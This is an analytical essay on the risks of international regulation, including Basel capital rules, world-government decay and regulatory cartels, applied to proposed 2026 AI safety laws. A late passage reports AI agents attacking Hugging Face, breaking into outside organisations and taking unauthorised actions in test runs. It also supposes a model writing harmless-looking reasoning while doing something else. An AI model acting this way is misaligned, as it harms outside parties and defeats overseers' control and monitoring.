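In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, set minimum *capital* requirements for international banks. Capital is money from a bank's owners, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank needed capital worth 8 percent of its assets, with the value of each asset multiplied by a risk weight.

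| \$1,000 held as | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| A loan to a business | 100% | \$80 |
| A home mortgage | 50% | \$40 |
| Highly rated mortgage-backed securities | 20% | \$16 |
| A US Treasury note | 0% | \$0 |

Mortgage-backed securities are claims on the payments from a pool of mortgages. The \$40 of capital that supported \$1,000 of mortgages could support \$2,500 of these securities. Romano (2019) argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that this difference led banks around the world to hold the same assets.

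The low weight for mortgages made sense in the 1980s, when most borrowers had good credit. By the mid-2000s lenders were also making *subprime* loans to people with poor credit, who could usually repay only if house prices kept rising. Securities built from these loans paid more but got the same high ratings, so banks needed no extra capital to hold them. When house prices fell, banks in many countries held the same bad assets and, because they used similar risk models, tried to sell them at the same time.

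As evidence, Romano, a law professor at Yale, notes that banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and concentrated on them more. She infers that investors who got no capital discount didn't find them attractive. Demand also came from outside the United States, where banks sponsored \$412 billion of the \$714 billion that commercial banks' funding vehicles had borrowed in dollars through short-term, asset-backed notes in January 2007.

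The best criticism is that banks grow alike even without regulators. *Appreciating diversity* summarises three reasons from the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner. Governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, no bank takes into account the risk that its similarity to others creates for the whole system, and managers copy one another. Romano concedes that this herding might have happened anyway, but thinks the discount steered banks towards particular assets. Her comparison with other investors is also weaker than it looks, because banks packaged mortgages for sale and held the securities they hadn't sold yet.

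National regulators also had more freedom than the argument implies. The Basel rules set a minimum, so any country could require more capital. Romano grants that US regulators could have raised the capital requirement for subprime assets on their own, and the American discount for highly rated securities came from a separate US rule. Canada applied the same accord but added stricter requirements and a limit on banks' total borrowing, and none of its banks failed in the crisis. The common rules probably made a shared mistake larger and spread it further, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused it.

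Romano accepts some common rules. A simple leverage ratio, which requires the same capital whatever a bank buys, gives banks no reason to buy the same things. For rules that do favour some assets, her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposes letting a country depart from the Basel standard if other countries' regulators approve. Those regulators would then monitor the results and end the departure if it made the whole system riskier. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) complain that Basel III, the post-crisis revision, ignored how similar the largest banks had become. If they are right that banks don't take into account the danger of resembling one another, less regulation won't be enough to produce variety.

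### Decay without rivals

A mistake like the one in the Basel rules becomes obvious when banks fail. Hanson worries more about a world government that gets worse so slowly that nobody notices. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he expects that as outside competition weakens, politicians will have more freedom to fight over the spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. Some systems rot while others keep improving, he writes, and he asks which kind a world government would be. When a large company collects so many old procedures that it can no longer adapt, a younger rival takes its customers, but a world government would have no rival to replace it.

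Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns comes fairly close to a test. From the 1630s the government confined almost all trade with Europeans to a few Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. Japan then had two centuries of peace, busy commerce and widespread literacy, but it fell far behind in ships and weapons. This became plain when American warships arrived in 1853, fifteen years before the regime fell, but nobody would have known it if Japan had been the whole world.

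Hanson's most detailed example of the danger is the *long reflection*. Several philosophers have proposed that once humanity has made its own extinction very unlikely, it should spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, reports suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

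1. Many people's small choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse.
2. So anyone who wanted to prevent irreversible change for centuries would have to control ordinary choices everywhere.
3. Only a world government could do that.
4. People who lived under it would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal.
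5. If ending the pause took a strong consensus, a small group could block the end.
6. So the pause might last forever.

The rise of the car fits the first premise. Nobody chose on behalf of humanity to build suburbs that people can't live in without driving, but rebuilding them now would cost trillions. Hanson concedes that the world could prevent a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, with far less coordination. He also accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, but he objects to stopping nearly all change for centuries.

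Some defenders reply that a reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Hanson answers that reversal always depends on how much people will sacrifice for it, and that if they will sacrifice anything, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. This seems too quick, since nobody could recall self-copying probes that had been spreading between the stars for a thousand years. But a ban on a short list of acts would not be the general halt he attacks, and his own concession would cover it.

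Others reply that the alternatives are worse, because AI might kill everyone or competition might reshape minds until little remains of present human values. Hanson has said he would prefer an unrestrained economy of emulated human minds to an eternal reflection. This part of the dispute is about what is worth preserving, so arguments about institutions will not settle it.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already argued that the long reflection would need its own conclusions before it could begin. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, but whether to have one is the sort of question the reflection is supposed to answer. He also thinks the pause would break down. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain enormously, each group has a reason to break the agreement, and a stronger one if it expects others to break it. Preventing this would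 take authoritarian institutions. Stocker considers whether an enormous computer could finish the reflection in days, which would leave little time for cheating, but people would still have to build it and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* offers a narrower variant. It argues that humans are too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and too unaware of this, to be ready to build extremely powerful AI, and that correcting these flaws will take a long time. Hanson's second premise applies much less to this variant, because people could hold back one technology while most of life continued to change. His fifth premise applies just as much, because somebody would have to decide when humanity was ready.

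More competent government might not help. Hanson once took some comfort in thinking that present forms of government would work badly at world scale and soon collapse. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries about *futarchy*, his own proposal for voters to choose goals while betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself and please its residents might prevent rivals from arising while humanity comfortably shrank toward extinction. The prospect of collapse also limits his argument about decay, because a government that decayed badly enough would lose the power to suppress rivals.

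### Totalitarianism with no outside world

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, thinks the worst danger is a world government that lasts because it is brutal. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived, and asks whether that was luck.

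In Caplan's account, defeat in war ended Nazi Germany, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure while millions starved. The Soviet Union and China changed through succession, because the next leaders didn't want to keep killing on that scale. Caplan attributes much of this to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system.

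A totalitarian government therefore faces a dilemma. If it allows contact with the outside world, its future leaders may lose faith in the system. If it prevents contact, it can't borrow ideas, and it will eventually fall behind its neighbours and become easy to overthrow. A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma because its officials would have no other society to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Somin stresses in his essay for the Cato Institute that its victims would also have nowhere to go.

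Technology could make such a state last longer. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would matter much, because fear already kept ordinary people quiet. He worries more about tools that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the party, or drugs that keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI might be another such tool, since Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. He presents this as a way for humanity to choose its future, but a dictator could use it to prevent the changes of heart that ended Stalinism.

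Caplan guesses that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if the number falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20 percent chance that a single world state will form. He admits that the figures are guesswork, and he already opposed centralization when he made them.

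Nick Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. It could, for example, stop one country from using a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger is what it might turn into. He also thought that modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to dominate others. For AI, this second reply looks weaker than it did in 2008, because a lead of a few months might be enough if a company's AI systems sped up its own research.

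Caplan's history also includes a point in favour of central power. Totalitarian governments can be very effective against dangers they take seriously, although they are bad at noticing disasters because people are afraid to report them. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. But he thinks people have often exaggerated such dangers, and that radical movements grow by doing so.

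### Regulators who copy one another anyway

All these arguments depend on separate countries behaving differently. Hanson cast doubt on this in *The World Forager Elite* (2020), where he asks why nuclear power stalled in so many countries at once. If nations compete, a ban in one should make the others keener to try the technology. He gives other examples of countries acting alike. Most copied American rules on aircraft and radio frequencies, and nearly all rejected human cloning. Early in 2020, health authorities abruptly agreed to treat COVID-19 differently from earlier viruses, with lockdowns and masks.

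Hanson's explanation is that educated elites around the world talk until they reach a consensus, much as he thinks bands of foragers settled disputes by gossip. Regulators then follow the consensus because people blame them far more for the failures of unusual policies. He concludes that policy varies more over time than from place to place, and that the world experiments far too little. One of his readers suggested that regulators converge because they are learning what works. Hanson had considered this but thought many of the shared policies were plainly not the best.

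Countries' policies differed more in Hanson's examples than he suggests. Weber and Gilman's *The Long Shadow Of The Future* describes three main patterns in the first COVID-19 outbreaks, with Singapore and Taiwan cutting off transmission early. Sweden kept most of its primary schools open in spring 2020. In 2021, Britain approved a trial that deliberately infected volunteers, though Hanson had said authorities everywhere rejected such trials. France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. After decades of copying the American system for radio frequencies, countries began to copy New Zealand, which auctioned frequency rights before the United States did.

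If Hanson is even partly right, national rivalry protects less variety than opponents of world government usually claim, so a treaty would destroy less of it. The errors of twenty governments are also less independent than they look, as the unilateralist's curse suggests. But a single exception can be very valuable. Sweden could legally keep its schools open because no binding global rule required it to close them, and every other country could study what happened.

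A written treaty does have one advantage over a consensus among elites, because it can include an end date and a procedure for changing it, whereas nobody can repeal a habit of copying. Someone who fears worldwide conformity should therefore worry about how easily a country can dissent, with or without a treaty.

### Weighing the two risks

Let $r$ be the yearly probability of a catastrophe that a global rule removes, and $L$ the loss from that catastrophe. Let $q$ be the yearly probability that the rule adds of a lasting bad regime, and $M$ the loss from that regime. Considering only these two risks, the rule is worth having when

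$$rL > qM.$$

Nobody knows these numbers, but published guesses can illustrate the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe this century at one in six, or about 0.18 percent a year. Caplan's 25 percent over a thousand years is about 0.029 percent a year. If a world state would halve Ord's risk and the two losses are equal, then $r$ is about 0.09 percent, three times $q$, and the world state looks worthwhile even on Caplan's pessimistic figure.

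The yearly comparison is misleading if one risk lasts longer than the other. Suppose humanity will be safe from Ord's dangers after a century, but can't dissolve the world state for a thousand years. Halving the risk for a century lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 8 percentage points, while the world state raises the chance of totalitarianism by about 25 points. This reverses the result of the yearly comparison, even though the yearly risks haven't changed.

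The next table uses invented numbers. Both losses are set at 100, the danger lasts a century, and the permanent agency lasts a thousand years. Each total is simply the yearly risk times the loss times the number of years.

| Arrangement | $r$ per year | $q$ per year | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty on frontier training that ends after ten years | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
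| The same treaty, with widespread cheating | 0.005% | 0.001% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A permanent agency that licenses all powerful computing | 0.08% | 0.01% | 8 | 10 |

The permanent agency prevents far more catastrophe than the treaty does, but it is still worse than no agency. That result depends on the agency lasting a thousand years. If people could dissolve it after a century, its added loss would fall to 1.

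Opponents can also dispute $M$. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, while a bad regime that fell after fifty years would be much less bad. Supporters of a treaty can argue that $q$ might be negative. If the most likely route to a world dictatorship is one government or company getting far ahead in AI, a treaty that prevents such a lead makes dictatorship less likely. Goldstein and Salib think that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, overestimate the probability of bad futures because they make too little use of economics and public choice theory. If so, $r$ may be smaller than Ord's figure implies.

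### What changes when the treaty covers only frontier AI

Correlated error is the most serious of these dangers for a narrow treaty, and it depends on how officials write the rules. A plain cap on training compute resembles a leverage ratio, since developers can use the permitted compute however they like, while the risk multipliers in Christoph's permit scheme resemble the Basel weights. If models that wrote out their reasoning for people to check needed half as many permits, nearly every developer would build them. If it then turned out that a capable model could write harmless reasoning while doing something else, the safeguard would fail in all of their laboratories at once.

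Leading developers already use similar chips and methods, so a treaty wouldn't be the only cause of such a failure. An exit clause would help little, because a country that left after the failure would have the same models as everyone else. An expiry date would help more, because governments would have to review the discount before it became as outdated as the Basel weights. Romano's peer review could let one country try a different safeguard, but the other countries would have to judge it before anyone knew how well it worked.

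A treaty on frontier training would leave the rest of society free to change, so Hanson's objection to the long reflection mostly doesn't apply. The remaining question is who has to agree before the treaty ends. If repeal must be unanimous, one government can keep the treaty in force forever. A treaty that expires after five years unless its members renew it has the opposite problem, because one government may be able to end it even while the danger is growing. Renewal by a large majority would avoid both extremes, but drafters still have to decide whether they are more worried about the treaty lasting too long or ending too soon.

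Caplan's argument applies least to such a treaty, because countries would keep their own police, armies and elections, and their citizens could still compare governments. But he also thinks that even a narrow body, such as a world environmental agency, would end up running much of its members' domestic policy if it had enough power to do its job, because so much of the economy affects the environment. Regulating AI chips raises a similar worry. Inspectors can control enriched uranium without monitoring how people use electricity, but the same chips may serve a hospital, a bank or a dangerous training run. An agency that had to distinguish these uses would learn a great deal about everyone who used the chips.

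The danger would be greater if the treaty let a single international laboratory build what it banned everyone else from building. Whoever controlled that laboratory might have a decisive advantage over every government, and a right to leave the treaty would be of little use to a country that was years behind.

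## International rules as cartels of regulators and firms

An international rule can do harm without anyone making a mistake, if the people who write it serve their own interests. In an ordinary cartel, rival sellers agree to keep prices high. A *regulatory cartel* is an agreement among governments that suppresses competition between their rules and benefits regulators or favoured firms.

Economists describe two ways international rules can work as cartels. In *collusion*, governments that all want stricter rules adopt them together, so that firms can't play one country off against another. Every government involved can consent, because each expects to gain. In *raising rivals' costs*, a country or firm already subject to strict rules imposes them on competitors that aren't. This usually takes a majority vote or some other form of pressure, because the competitors lose.

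### Two governments that fear losing capital

*The Political Economy of Labor Market Regulation by the European Union* (Vaubel 2007) analyses both mechanisms with a model of two countries. Each government has an ideal level of labour regulation, perhaps because unions want it, and also wants investment, which raises wages and tax revenue. Investors prefer the country with lighter rules.

Vaubel used graphs, but simple algebra gives much the same results. Let $r_i$ be the strictness of country $i$'s rules, $r_j$ the strictness of the other country's, $b_i$ the government's ideal and $k$ the importance of losing investment. Government $i$'s score is

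$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - b_i)^2 - k(r_i - r_j).$$

A government that decides alone sets $r_i = b_i - k$, which is less than it would like. The table uses $k = 2$.

| Situation | Rules in country 1 | Rules in country 2 | Score of government 1 | Score of government 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideals of 10 and 9.5, separate decisions | 8 | 7.5 | −3 | −1 |
| Ideals of 10 and 9.5, one common rule | 9.75 | 9.75 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
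| Ideals of 10 and 6, separate decisions | 8 | 4 | −10 | 6 |
| Ideals of 10 and 6, common rule chosen by country 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −8 |

When the ideals are close, both governments gain from a common rule, so they can collude. When the ideals are far apart, government 2 attracts a lot of investment with its lighter rules and would reject any common rule, since even one set at its own ideal would give it a score of only 0. Government 1 can then impose a common rule only by outvoting government 2, which tightens government 1's rules by 2 and government 2's by 6. In this version, the governments can voluntarily agree on a common rule only if their ideals differ by less than $k/2$.

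The scores measure what governments want, which may not be what is good for their citizens. Vaubel thinks labour regulation stops people from making deals that would benefit them, such as accepting less job protection for higher pay. A reader who thinks workers need that protection will see an international agreement on labour regulation as a success.

### Forty European labour rules

Until 1987, European labour rules needed the consent of every member state. The Single European Act then allowed a large weighted majority to adopt many of them, and Vaubel counted at least 40 such regulations over the next two decades. He reports broad agreement among researchers that many, and perhaps most, would have failed under unanimity.

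If governments were colluding to stop a race to the bottom, national rules should have weakened first, but Vaubel found no striking wave of deregulation. Employment protection didn't fall before 1986 and fell only very slightly from 1986 to 1991, when it was still historically high everywhere he had data for except Spain. It did fall after 1991, once capital could move freely, so governments may have acted because they expected this. The lack of earlier deregulation counts against the defense of the European rules as a response to deregulation, but it also counts against the collusion theory.

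Vaubel found better evidence of raising rivals' costs. In 1990, 16 percent of British workers worked more than 48 hours a week, compared with 6.8 percent across the Community. The Working Time Directive of 1993 set a 48-hour limit. Britain abstained and then challenged it in court without success. France, which had invented a right for artists and their heirs to share in the resale price of art, promoted a European version. London, which had about 70 percent of the EU's art market, had no such right. Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Austria opposed the law but couldn't block it, and all four eventually voted for it. A unanimous vote can therefore include governments that oppose a law but know they will lose.

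The evidence from the contents of the laws is more mixed. Vaubel compared five labour directives with earlier national rules. The one on part-time work changed little in the large member states, while the Machinery Directive of 1989 was stricter than any previous national law. But a common standard also lets a manufacturer sell the same machine in every member state, a benefit unrelated to cartels. Vaubel acknowledges that collusion and raising rivals' costs are often hard to tell apart, and that nobody had properly tested whether freer trade and capital movements had weakened national labour rules.

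Companies that ask for common rules to save paperwork may get stricter rules than they expected. The economist Robert Higgs predicted from the history of American medical-device regulation that international harmonization would make regulatory hurdles at least as high as the highest that existed before.

### What officials gain

Some officials may prefer international rules out of self-interest. The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 2003 that regulators turn to international coordination when competition from other jurisdictions threatens to leave them with little to regulate. Vaubel suggests that a labour minister also has a motive to negotiate in Brussels, because there she escapes much of the control that her cabinet colleagues and parliament would have over her at home. Rules are also cheap for the institutions that make them. The EU can't raise its own taxes, but it can pass a directive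 that employers have to pay for.

McGinnis (2003), in *The political economy of international antitrust harmonization*, adds that officials can earn favours from companies. An antitrust official who pursues a company helps its competitors, who may reward her. A company may also reward an official for leaving it alone, but only if it believes she might otherwise pursue it. He therefore expects officials to want more power to intervene than is good for consumers, and he expects the problem to be worse in an international body because voters have less control over it.

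Supporters of a single world antitrust law point out that companies now must comply with many national laws, and that the strictest often governs what a global company can do. McGinnis replies that these compliance costs are small compared with the harm of choosing a bad rule for everyone. Small or closed economies may need different antitrust law from large, open ones, and an international rule is hard to change once countries have adopted it. Conflicts between national laws can also attract public attention and lead to better laws.

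McGinnis instead proposes a modest rule, enforced through the World Trade Organization, against antitrust laws that discriminate against foreign companies. Each country could still decide how strict to be, which would leave room for experiments. But the rule wouldn't prevent every harm countries do to one another. For example, a government could still let its exporters fix prices as long as only foreign customers paid them. An AI agreement modelled on this rule would stop countries from using safety as an excuse to exclude foreign models, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous model built abroad.

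### Bootleggers and Baptists

Firms can want costly rules too. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing proposed US regulations in the 1970s. He had planned to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew quite a bit and that industry representatives sometimes worried he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol without competition.

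A rule can help a company even while raising its costs. Suppose compliance costs every firm \$20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with \$20 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with \$40 million. If the start-up closes and its customers bring the large firm more than \$20 million in extra profit, the rule leaves the large firm better off. The R Street Institute points out that such alliances between industry and campaigners don't have to be cynical, since people in an industry may share the campaigners' concerns, but says the burden still tends to fall hardest on small firms and newcomers.

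Yandle applied his theory to AI in the Reason article *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems, and compared the moment to the invention of the printing press. Yandle replied that Elizabeth I had also licensed printing, by assigning rights to members of a guild. He allowed that Altman might be altruistic, but thought a company that helped write the standards would gain an advantage over everyone who had to meet them later. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. That makes his earlier request look less sincere, but it also suggests that large AI companies don't welcome every rule that burdens smaller ones.

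Bootleggers' support for a law doesn't show whether the Baptists are right about it. A ban on lead in petrol would have been a good idea even if every company that supported it sold a substitute.

### The global minimum tax

The OECD's minimum tax, which Somin opposes, is the most prominent recent agreement that critics call a cartel. In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay tax of at least 15 percent in every country where they operate.

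Suppose a covered company earns \$100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 percent. It pays \$5 million there, and its home government may collect the other \$10 million needed to reach the 15 percent minimum. If the home government doesn't, other countries where the group operates may. The low-tax country can also collect the \$10 million itself, and it has little reason not to, because the company will usually have to pay some government anyway. Many cartels break up because each member can gain by undercutting the others. The agreement reduces that gain, because a country that taxes below the minimum mostly gives up revenue to other countries.

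Governments had been undercutting one another's tax rates before the minimum tax deal. The average headline corporate tax rate among the countries the OECD tracks fell from about 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in 2021. In this respect, the minimum tax fits the collusion theory better than Vaubel's labour rules do. The deal also put pressure on countries that had benefited from low taxes, such as Ireland, whose rate was 12.5 percent.

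But high-tax countries were also losing revenue on business that companies had never moved. A company can sell software in France and record the profit in Bermuda by having its French branch pay a Bermudan one for the right to use the brand. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. Ireland is engaging in ordinary competition if it attracts a factory with low taxes, but if Bermuda attracts only the paperwork, it is collecting fees for helping companies avoid other countries' taxes.

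The agreement partly reflects this difference. It exempts an amount of profit that depends on a company's payroll and physical assets in each country, so governments can still compete a little for factories. It also exempts pension funds and most income from international shipping. These exemptions mostly fit the idea that governments were trying to stop companies from moving paper profits, though the shipping industry also had long-standing tax privileges to defend.

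The largest exemption is harder to justify that way. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the deal to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to spare US-based corporate groups, and Congress dropped the tax. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted the arrangement, for which only the United States qualified at first. Groups with American parents no longer face the top-up taxes that other governments charge on profits earned outside their borders, though they still owe any domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate.

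America has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets a company average its taxes across countries, which a German competitor can't do. A high bill in Germany can therefore make up for a low one in Bermuda. Many governments could originally defend the global minimum tax as protection against a real loss, but its main exemption went to the country most able to retaliate. Critics are right that the exemption looks more like bargaining among governments than a consistent principle, although it leaves more tax competition in place than the original deal would have.

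### How to tell a cartel from a response to real harm

Governments that harm one another have an innocent reason to coordinate. In Vaubel's model, country 1 wants stricter rules in country 2 because it is losing investment. It would also want stricter rules there if it feared a virus escaping from country 2's laboratories. In both cases the two governments would regulate more together than apart, so we can't tell from their agreement which explanation is correct. Breton, whom Majone quotes as a severe critic of European harmonization, accepted that governments can cooperate and compete at the same time, as long as they aren't colluding.

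The two explanations do predict differences in who benefits and how an agreement treats newcomers.

| Observation | If governments or firms formed a cartel | If they are preventing a real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the rule | Mostly lost business or tax revenue | Damage, or a demonstrable risk, to people abroad |
| Who gains | Officials and established firms, while customers pay | People exposed to the danger, most of them outside the industry |
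| Quotas | Established firms get them free | Anyone can buy or earn them on equal terms |
| Exemptions | Go to powerful countries and firms | Go to activities that do little harm |
| New firms | Stay out even if they could meet the standard | Stay out only if they can't operate safely |

None of these observations is conclusive alone. When Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, it gave most of the permits to existing plants free, largely to win votes, but the limits addressed the real problem of acid rain. Firms that made substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals also gained from the agreement to phase those chemicals out. And a rule that prevents an unprecedented disaster will do badly on the question of earlier harm, even if the rule is right.

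Any expensive safety rule will keep some firms out, so a fall in the number of new firms is evidence of a cartel only if the excluded firms could have met the safety standard, or if the rule includes requirements that make entry harder without making anyone safer.

### The charge against the AI laboratories

Several people accused Amodei of self-interest after his first essay in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked for a slowdown. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. His argument therefore supports regulation that companies don't control, rather than no regulation.

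Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new rules. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reported that Ferguson didn't name Anthropic, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the week before for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. Such a request is probably the best ground for suspicion, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a company that made such an agreement for safety could still enjoy the higher profits.

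After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that regulation designed for companies with armies of lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. He also said Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quoted him, along with a critic who thought Anthropic had missed its own schedule and wanted the law to make competitors wait. Karpf had accused the company of asking for a slowdown while it was ahead, so critics disagree about whether Anthropic made the request because it was ahead or because it wasn't.

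Anthropic says it has made sacrifices of its own. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei has also claimed that the company probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October.

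Outsiders can't easily check how much companies give up by taking these steps. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in October, and described it as a way to protect the model from theft. A company might have wanted that delay anyway. Anthropic also released two powerful models on 9 November, though it restricted one to vetted organisations. According to thezvi, the evaluators have so far received less access than originally promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

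Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement. Investors may have expected the proposed law to protect Anthropic from competition, but they may also have liked the security work or been buying back into a share that had fallen the week before. Comparing Anthropic's share price with those of its rivals would help distinguish these explanations, since a law that excluded newcomers should benefit other large AI companies too.

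The large companies also disagree with one another. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that customers won't use AI agents that disobey them and that companies face liability for harm, so each laboratory already has reason to be careful. As an example, he said Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks regulation would hurt American companies in competition with China. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the November proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

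A rule can divide large firms as well as burden small ones, because it costs least for firms that already comply. If the only aim were to burden small firms, Meta should support the rule, since it can easily afford the lawyers. Opponents also have interests to protect, as Nvidia sells chips that a slowdown would make less valuable, and Meta would rather not have a regulator decide when it may release a model.

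### How the proposals do on the tests

Before the companies asked for rules, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's had broken into outside organisations. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker, and an Anthropic model was responsible for 17 of them. These incidents did much less damage than the disasters the limits are meant to prevent, so they support having some rules more than they support any particular limit. But they came from leading laboratories, to which the proposed rules would apply.

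None of the proposals gives established companies free quotas. But if those companies could keep selling their existing models while newcomers needed approval to build equivalent ones, the existing models could become a kind of free quota.

The exemptions mostly count against the cartel explanation. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, and Diario TI reports that he also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws and doesn't want regulation to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally ask for a single national rule and protection from liability. But Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and foreign data centres, which would raise costs for Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He has security reasons for this, but Freedom Bunker notes that American firms have come to rely on Chinese models that can cost a thirtieth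 as much to run.

Congress hasn't passed a law, so its effect on new firms can't be measured yet. Frontier training is already so expensive that regulation might add little to the barrier to entry. If a training run costs \$1 billion and compliance costs \$20 million, the rule raises the cost of entry by 2 percent. Waiting several months for an official's approval could do much more harm to a company that is quickly spending its investors' money.

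It is also unclear who would gain. Only a much more capable model would trigger Amodei's waiting period, so the rule would often bind the leader first and give others time to catch up. A leader that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule, but a company that expected to fall behind or feared what the leader would build might.

The proposals look more like a response to a real danger than an attempt to exclude rivals, and less suspicious than Altman's 2023 request for licences. The main exception is the request to let competitors coordinate. A legislature could also turn a reasonable proposal into a cartel when it fills in the details, because lobbyists will have much more influence over a definition in the small print than over a public essay.

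An international agreement could add Vaubel's version of the problem, in which the rivals are countries. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a strict limit and pressed everyone else to accept it. Their companies could keep selling the advanced models they had already built, while a company in India or Brazil couldn't legally train a competing one. The limit might still be necessary for safety, but it would also protect the lead of the two countries with the best models. They could answer the charge of self-interest more convincingly if they let other countries vote on the limit and gave them access to the existing models on fair terms.

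### Design choices that would change the verdict

If an AI limit took the form of permits, the government would have to decide who gets them. Suppose it issues 100 permits worth \$10 million each. If it gave 20 to each of five established companies, each would receive \$200 million in permits for free, and a newcomer would have to buy from competitors who might refuse to sell. If the government auctioned the permits instead, the public would receive the \$1 billion and a newcomer could bid. Companies that still supported the limit would do so even though it cost them money, which would make their concern about safety easier to believe. But a rich company might buy more permits than it needed to keep them from rivals, so the government would also have to limit how many one company could hold and cancel those it didn't use.

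A size exemption protects start-ups, but an abrupt threshold may stop them from growing. If crossing it costs \$20 million a year, a company just below it has a strong reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger one. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties as a company grows. They would also have to base the exemption on what a company's models can do, because a small company with a dangerous model can harm as many people as a large one.

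Independent evaluators make it harder for a company to write its own rules, but only if it doesn't choose and pay them. If few people are qualified to do this work, established companies may already employ or host most of them, and a newcomer that can't legally train a model without an evaluator will have to wait for one. A public agency could assign evaluators and charge every company according to its size.

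Evaluators who move between companies could also help them collude. Yandle warned in Reason that when AI companies test products together under a regulator's supervision, each learns what the others are developing. An evaluator should therefore be allowed to report a laboratory's violations to the government, but not to tell the laboratory's competitors when its next model is coming.

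## Whether markets price the risk of catastrophe

People who trust neither regulators nor AI companies can look at what investors do with their own money. Goldstein and Salib describe stock, commodity, options and insurance markets as continuous predictions, and say these markets reward anyone who produces information that shifts the consensus. If markets predict disasters in the same way, a government could estimate the danger of AI from prices and would not need a global authority to do it.

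### What a price needs

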